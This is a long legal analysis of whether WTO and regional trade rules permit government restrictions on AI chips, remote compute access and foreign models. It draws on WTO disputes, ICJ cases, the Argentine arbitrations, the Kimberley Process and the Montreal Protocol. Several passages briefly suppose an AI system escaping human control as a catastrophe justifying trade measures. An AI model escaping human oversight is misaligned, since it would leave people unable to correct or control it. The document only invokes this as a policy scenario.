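On 19 November 2026 Commerce brought in a rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a 2022 model. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer's parent company is American.

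This rule is a version of measure A and breaks GATT much more clearly than the June order does. It also breaches most-favoured-nation treatment by singling out five countries. The defence is clearer too, since the government can say that Chinese companies rent abroad what they cannot import, and some of them supply the army. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, cited national security in general and did not mention any military. A complainant would say that a threshold of 760 older chips catches many ordinary businesses and is far below what developers use to train frontier models.

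The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's control category for model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. A complainant challenging the June order could ask why a government that feared foreign access to a model had dropped its general control on weights.

The other measure, a bar on Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, is only a proposal. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who want the bar. They argue that American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and that removing them later would take years.

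The government might not need an exception for the federal contracts. GATT's national treatment rule does not apply to products that a government buys for its own purposes, and GATS has a similar carve-out for services. China has not joined the separate WTO agreement on government procurement, which binds only the members that have joined it. In a 2016 ruling on Indian solar power, however, the Appellate Body refused to apply the GATT carve-out to a preference for Indian solar cells, because the government was buying electricity, not the cells. By analogy, if an agency buys a software system and forbids the contractor to use a Chinese model while writing it, China could argue that the government is not buying the model.

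The ban on use in sensitive infrastructure (measure C) would apply to private power companies and hospitals, so the procurement carve-out would not cover it. The government would have to defend the ban with evidence about the models.

### What a win would bring

WTO remedies apply only to future conduct, so a losing member owes no compensation for harm it has already done. A complainant must normally wait 60 days after requesting consultations before it can request a panel, or 20 days in urgent cases. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they ended before any member could have requested a panel.

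The tax credit dispute moved at the usual pace. China asked for consultations in March 2024 and requested a panel that July. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States — Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* (2024), the panel's members were not in place until 19 December. They reported on 30 January 2026, 22 months after China asked for consultations.

A panel can still rule on a measure that has ended, but it usually has nothing left to recommend. The only known court case over the order also ended once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and then dropped the suit.

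A complainant might therefore challenge what remained after 30 June. Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the requirements back, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over foreign partners for Mythos 5, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Trade law can reach an informal system like this. The 1988 GATT panel on Japanese chips found that government pressure on companies could restrict exports even without a binding order. But an informal system would be much harder to prove than controls set out in a letter.

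If the United States lost, it could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. It did this in the tax credits case on 23 February 2026, according to the South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). The panel had recommended that the credits be withdrawn by 1 October, and the appeal kept that recommendation from taking effect.

Some members have closed this escape among themselves through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators, under an existing provision of the WTO's dispute rules. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants in March 2026, among them China, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore. The United States, India, South Korea and Taiwan are not on the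 list. An AI restriction is therefore much more exposed to a binding ruling if the EU or Japan imposes it than if the United States does. China could take an EU ban on a Chinese model to a binding ruling, but neither China nor the EU could do the same over an American licence.

A country that wins a binding ruling against a large economy may still gain little. After the United States failed to comply with the gambling ruling, Antigua asked for the right to impose trade retaliation worth 3.4 billion dollars a year. USTR replied in its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) that this was nearly four times the size of Antigua's economy and that the true loss was at most half a million dollars. The arbitrator allowed 21 million dollars a year, less than one per cent of what Antigua had requested.

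Antigua could restrict few American services without hurting itself, so the WTO allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights (Intellectual Property Watch, *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection*, 2013). Wohl, in *The Antigua-United States*, thought this kind of retaliation could give small countries more leverage but might be difficult and costly to manage.

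A country cut off from a frontier model could end up with even less. Arbitrators usually measure injury by the complainant's lost exports, and a country that cannot buy access to a model has mainly lost imports. It could count only the sales its own companies missed because they lacked the model. Suspending intellectual property rights would not replace the model either, because the weights would still be on the developer's servers.

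## Could another treaty or a new WTO decision give firmer ground?

The WTO exceptions fit worst when a government restricts AI because it fears an accident abroad and there is no hostile army or crisis between states. Some other trade agreements give such a government more freedom, but only in relation to the other parties to those agreements.

### Security clauses without a list

Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020), in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*, count 291 regional and preferential trade agreements with a security exception, and find that most use wording similar to GATT Article XXI. The exception in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) is worded differently. It lets a party apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests", and does not mention nuclear materials, military supply or emergencies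 (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023).

The trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), whose parties include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, has almost the same clause. DFAT's *Exceptions and General Provisions* reproduces the text from the original version, which the United States signed and later abandoned. Only the words "it considers necessary" are very similar to Article XXI, although Van den Bossche and Akpofure describe the CPTPP clause as a whole that way.

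The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Essential Security for the United States in TPP and Beyond* (2015) traces the clause to the model investment treaty that the United States adopted in 2004. Hrynkiv (2023), in *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law*, recounts that American negotiators had wanted a similar clause in the talks on NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, but Canada held out for stricter review. The parties compromised on separate clauses for investment, energy and other trade. In the 2018 USMCA, the United States got the broad version for all three.

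Under either agreement, a party could restrict chips or models by naming the prevention of an AI accident as an essential security interest, without linking the buyer to an army or proving an emergency. A panel could probably still ask whether the party was acting in good faith. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea goes further, with a footnote that requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies once a party invokes it.

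This freedom matters because these agreements are clearer about AI than WTO law. Both forbid discrimination against other parties' "digital products" without settling whether such products are goods or services. Measure C, the ban on a foreign model, would therefore breach them if it spared similar domestic models, however a panel classified the model. The USMCA also bars a party from demanding access to a program's source code as a condition of sale, which could affect some safety inspections. A party could also defend its measure under the general exceptions, which both agreements borrow from the GATT and GATS, but it would then have to prove necessity.

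Canada's experience shows the drawback of such a broad clause. *Any CUSMA Extension Should Close that National Security Loophole* (Herman, 2026) describes US security tariffs on Canadian cars, steel, aluminium and copper. (CUSMA is the Canadian name for the USMCA.) *The USMCA Review (If the USMCA Survives!)* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025) says Canada and Mexico have little recourse under the agreement, despite side letters meant to restrain these tariffs. A clause that excuses tariffs on cars would excuse almost any AI restriction, whether or not the government sincerely feared a catastrophe.

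Herman wants a new clause that limits security measures to extraordinary circumstances, requires consultations and allows a third party to review the measures' scope. A government imposing them would also have to show that its trading partner had contributed significantly to the problem. That condition would make it hard to refuse chips to Canada, unless Canadian firms were passing them on to dangerous buyers.

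The USMCA's parties may instead avoid the dispute by adopting the same controls. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Economic Security* notes that in July 2026 Mexico brought its dual-use export controls closer to the American ones.

None of these clauses excuses a breach of WTO rules, because each applies only to "this Agreement". Canada could challenge an American chip restriction at the WTO, where the United States would have to defend it under Article XXI and its list. In 2015 the Appellate Body refused to let Peru use its free trade agreement with Guatemala to justify a levy on food imports that broke WTO rules.

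### What the International Court of Justice has reviewed

Older treaties also have security clauses without a list, but they protect "necessary" measures, not measures that a party "considers necessary". The International Court of Justice applied such a clause in 1986, after the United States had mined Nicaragua's ports, attacked its oil installations and imposed a trade embargo. The court asked whether the risk to American security was reasonable, and whether the measures were necessary and not merely useful.

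In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice accepted that essential security interests extend well beyond armed attack, but found that the mining and the attacks could not possibly have been necessary to protect them. It rejected the security defence for the embargo for lack of evidence. President Reagan had declared Nicaragua's policies a threat in May 1985, although they had not changed in four years of American criticism. The United States did not explain the timing because it had refused to take part in this stage of the case. A government that suddenly banned a type of AI model after tolerating it for years would also have to explain what had changed, and could point to a new test result.

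The court contrasted the treaty with GATT Article XXI, which already contained the words "it considers". The United States can cite this to support its view that Article XXI is self-judging, although the remark was an aside about GATT, which the court was not applying.

In the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), Iran complained that American warships had destroyed its oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States relied on a similar clause and said it was responding to Iranian attacks on ships, including a mine that had damaged one of its warships. Other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of mines found on an Iranian vessel. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the defence.

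That standard was strict because the United States had used force, and a tribunal might ask for less proof from a government that had only refused an export licence. Iran still lost its claim because the treaty protected commerce between the two countries, and at the time of the attacks the platforms were either under repair or already cut off from the American market by an embargo. The same could happen with Measure B, the licence for foreign access to a model. Its defence could be weak, but that would not matter if the licence breached no obligation.

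### Argentina's crisis

Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Its government cut the link between the peso and the dollar and froze the prices that gas and electricity companies could charge. American investors sued under a 1991 investment treaty, which excused measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The tribunals mostly agreed that a crisis without war could qualify, but they disagreed about whether this one did.

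| Case | Did the crisis excuse Argentina? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | no | an annulment committee found errors of law but let the ruling on this point stand |
| LG&E (2006) | yes, for 17 months | liable only for losses outside that period |
| Enron and Sempra (2007) | no | awards of over $106 million and $128 million, both later annulled |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | yes, for nearly everything | $2.8 million of the $112 million claimed |

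The CMS tribunal thought Argentina's crisis was severe, but not a total economic and social collapse. The Continental Casualty tribunal rejected total collapse as the threshold, reasoning that such protection would be pointless "if there is nothing left to protect" (IISD, *Continental Casualty v. Argentina*, 2018). Argentina largely won that case, according to Vis-Dunbar (2008).

This is the most useful reasoning in these cases for an AI catastrophe, because it allows a government to act before the worst happens. But Argentina's government acted when people were already rioting and losing their savings, and no tribunal in these cases excused a measure against a crisis that had not begun.

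The LG&E decision, published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, sets conditions that a government restricting AI would find hard to meet. The tribunal drew on the general international law of necessity, under which a state may break an obligation to escape a grave peril. The danger must be extremely serious and imminent, and the government must establish it objectively, not just consider it possible. The excuse lasts only as long as the emergency, so Argentina's obligations resumed the day after the date the tribunal set as the end of the crisis.

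The International Court of Justice took a more flexible view of imminence in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because the environmental damage it feared was uncertain. A loss of control of AI could happen soon, but nobody can show that it is inevitable, so this reasoning would help a government facing rising seas more than one facing AI.

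A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the emergency. The Enron and Sempra tribunals found that Argentina had helped cause its economic crisis, as Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* explains, while the LG&E tribunal found no serious evidence that it had. The United States and China would both be open to this objection because most frontier AI developers are based there.

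These rulings do not bind WTO panels, but they suggest that removing the list from Article XXI would not by itself protect an AI restriction. If the new clause used "necessary" without "it considers", the government would still have to prove that the danger was near and the measure was needed.

### Changing the rules inside the WTO

WTO members can add a legal basis themselves. They normally decide by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. If consensus fails, the WTO's founding agreement requires the votes shown in the table.

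| Route | Votes out of 166 | Who can rely on it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | 125 (three quarters) | the members it names | needs exceptional circumstances, an end date and yearly reviews |
| Binding interpretation | 125 (three quarters) | all members | can clarify a clause but not amend it |
| Amendment | 111 (two thirds) to propose it, then 111 to accept it | members that accept it | binds nobody else |

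The Kimberley Process is the model for a waiver. In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars by selling rough diamonds. Since 2003, participating governments have certified each shipment of rough diamonds and refused to trade them with countries outside the scheme. The scheme restricts trade and discriminates between WTO members, so the participants asked for a waiver. The General Council granted it to eleven participants in May 2003, backdated it to January and later renewed it. The decision left open whether the ordinary exceptions would have covered the scheme anyway, so the participants did not have to admit a breach.

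A similar waiver could cover measure A, the export licence for chips. Like diamonds, advanced chips are small, valuable goods that come from a few places and could travel with a certificate. Weights are harder to cover because anyone can copy them. The bigger obstacle is political, because many governments want advanced chips and any of them could block consensus. In March 2026, just two members blocked the extension of the e-commerce moratorium. The diamond waiver faced less resistance because the main producers and buyers had already agreed on the scheme, and few governments wanted to defend trade in conflict diamonds.

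Even in an emergency, WTO members may not act quickly. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked for a waiver of intellectual property rules on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. Members took 20 months to agree on a much narrower decision, while millions of people died.

A binding interpretation could state that an "emergency in international relations" includes an AI system that has escaped human control. It could hardly cover a system that might escape one day, because the WTO's founding agreement forbids using interpretations to get around the amendment procedure. The American proposal to end review of security claims would also use an interpretation. Hrynkiv suggests using one to list the areas that count as security, such as cyberspace and critical infrastructure, but expects the list to become outdated quickly. Hrynkiv also thinks consensus is unlikely because members disagree about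 which threats matter most. Cybersecurity, for example, may seem less pressing to some poor countries than to the United States.

Members could instead amend Article XXI to add a new exception. Hrynkiv proposes one for "novel" security threats that governments cannot define in advance. A UN General Assembly resolution recognising the threat would help to show that a government invoking the exception was acting in good faith. That government would also have to compensate the members it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation from the first year. A government that sincerely feared a catastrophe would presumably accept these terms, whereas one that wanted to protect its industry would have less to gain from the exception.

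One version would fix an annual payment in advance, perhaps based on the size of the affected economies. That would suit a small country that is cut off from AI chips and has little power to retaliate. Hrynkiv prefers trade compensation because payments would let rich countries buy their way out of their obligations and leave them no reason to lift a measure.

The first amendment to a WTO agreement, which made it easier to export cheap medicines, took from 2005 to 2017 to come into force. An amendment on AI would probably take as long, and a member that refused to accept it could still sue under the old text.

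### A treaty among willing states

Hrynkiv expects new security rules to start in regional agreements and reach the WTO later. States worried about AI could likewise start with a safety treaty that limited trade with outsiders. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did this. Its parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty in 1990, and later had to stop exporting to them. Producers therefore could not escape the rules by moving abroad, and outsiders had a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually did, and nobody challenged the trade bans in the GATT or the WTO.

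No tribunal has tested the model because no one has challenged it. If a country outside the treaty sued, the treaty would not bind that country, because treaties bind only the states that accept them. The 2006 panel on genetically modified crops went further, holding that it had to consider another treaty only if all WTO members were parties to it. The defendants would therefore still have to prove that an exception applied, most likely the one for human life in GATT Article XX(b).

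The treaty would be useful evidence that many governments considered the danger real and the trade limits necessary, and that the defendants had tried to negotiate before acting alone. It would best answer the charge of protectionism if outsiders could join on the same terms. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties trade with an outsider they find to be complying with its rules. An AI treaty with a similar provision would penalise unsafe conduct rather than refusal to sign, so its trade limits would have a better chance under the chapeau.

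### Certifying whole countries

Measure D, which restricts imports from countries with weak AI rules, comes from a proposal of this kind. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for enforcing international safety standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

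An international body that certifies countries does not have to inspect every developer, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments and not airlines. But certifying countries is a weakness in trade law. The American shrimp ban failed in 1998 partly because it excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught with nets that spared turtles. Once the United States admitted such shipments, its revised rules survived a challenge in 2001. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country would have the same complaint. The international body could certify that developer individually, but the developer's government would then feel less pressure to improve its laws.

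The import ban is also very broad. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning imports of goods that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but did not contain them, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Goods made using AI somewhere in their supply chain raise the same difficulty, since a toy may contain no AI even though its designer used a chatbot. As more companies use AI, the ban would come close to an embargo on everything from the uncertified country. A panel could hardly find such a ban necessary to protect human life. A ban limited to models and products containing them would be much easier to defend.

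Chip controls have become more central in later proposals. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, far fewer than leading developers already used. The coalition would also track advanced chips and withhold them from countries outside it.

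A ban on selling chips to outsiders would need an exception, as measure A does, but its defence would be much stronger because the coalition's own companies could not use chips for large training runs either. The defence could still fail if an outsider offered to admit inspectors without joining the treaty and the coalition refused.

The draft depends on the United States and China joining, and neither has agreed to. A coalition without them would have to restrict trade with both. Of the two, only China could get a binding ruling in a dispute with the EU or Japan, through the interim appeal arrangement.
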